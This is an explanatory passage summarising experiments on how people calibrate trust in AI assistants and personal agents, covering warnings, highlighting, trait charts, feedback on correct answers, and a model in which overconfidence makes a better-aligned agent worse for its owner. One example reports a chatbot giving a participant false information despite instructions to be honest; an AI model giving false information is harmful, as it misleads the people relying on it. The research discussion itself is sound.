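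Only the reminder reliably improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. It may stop working once people have seen it many times. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good estimates in full. Leaving out the answer helped people resist bad advice, but they took significantly longer and, on the bean task, were more likely to ignore good advice. None of the three reliably improved people's final answers. Participants got 46 per cent of the logic questions right after seeing the advice. They would have got 62 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

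Blanket suspicion is especially harmful when an assistant is usually right. If 90 of its 100 replies are good and a warning makes someone reject 15 more at random, they will lose 13 or 14 good replies to avoid one or two bad ones.

Those participants were using a general assistant, whereas Karny and colleagues studied people who had written their own chatbot's instructions. Before the chat, about half of them saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted traits. Those who saw the chart later trusted their chatbots more than the others did (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and their final instructions produced much the same traits. It is doubtful that the chart raised trust, because the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ reliably between the groups.

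The chart did help at least one participant notice a problem. They had explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the chart that it had little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. But participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and a popular tool that raises trust without improving the chatbot could make overconfidence worse.

Showing people which answers were wrong has better support. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, learning the correct answers made people better at telling a good advisor from a bad one. But someone has to know the correct answers. For a personal agent, only the owner can supply them, and that may be the work they wanted to hand over. The examples should also include successes in their true proportion, because people new to prompting sometimes abandon a good prompt after one failure.

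No trial appears to have measured whether writers make better forecasts for their own assistants when someone else chooses the tests. Using another person would take time and could compromise writers' privacy, since some of Fell's participants put health conditions, political affiliations or past homelessness into their agents' descriptions.

Fell suggested limiting agents to subjects on which tests have shown good alignment, but did not try it. This may work better than a general warning, because Ahn and colleagues found that replicas captured individual differences much better on questions about people's support for policies than on other questions. An owner could let an agent answer questions about policy support and answer the rest themselves, though each subject would need enough test questions to give a stable score.

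Even when an agent improves, its owner's beliefs about it still need correcting. He and colleagues show mathematically that a better-aligned system can leave someone who is overconfident in it worse off. Suppose a person's own decisions fall 8 points short of their ideal, an agent's fall 18 points short, and the person thinks the agent's errors are half their real size. The person expects the agent to fall 9 points short, so they keep deciding for themselves. If the developer then reduces the agent's error to 12 points, the person expects an error of 6 and hands the decisions over, which makes their results 4 points worse.
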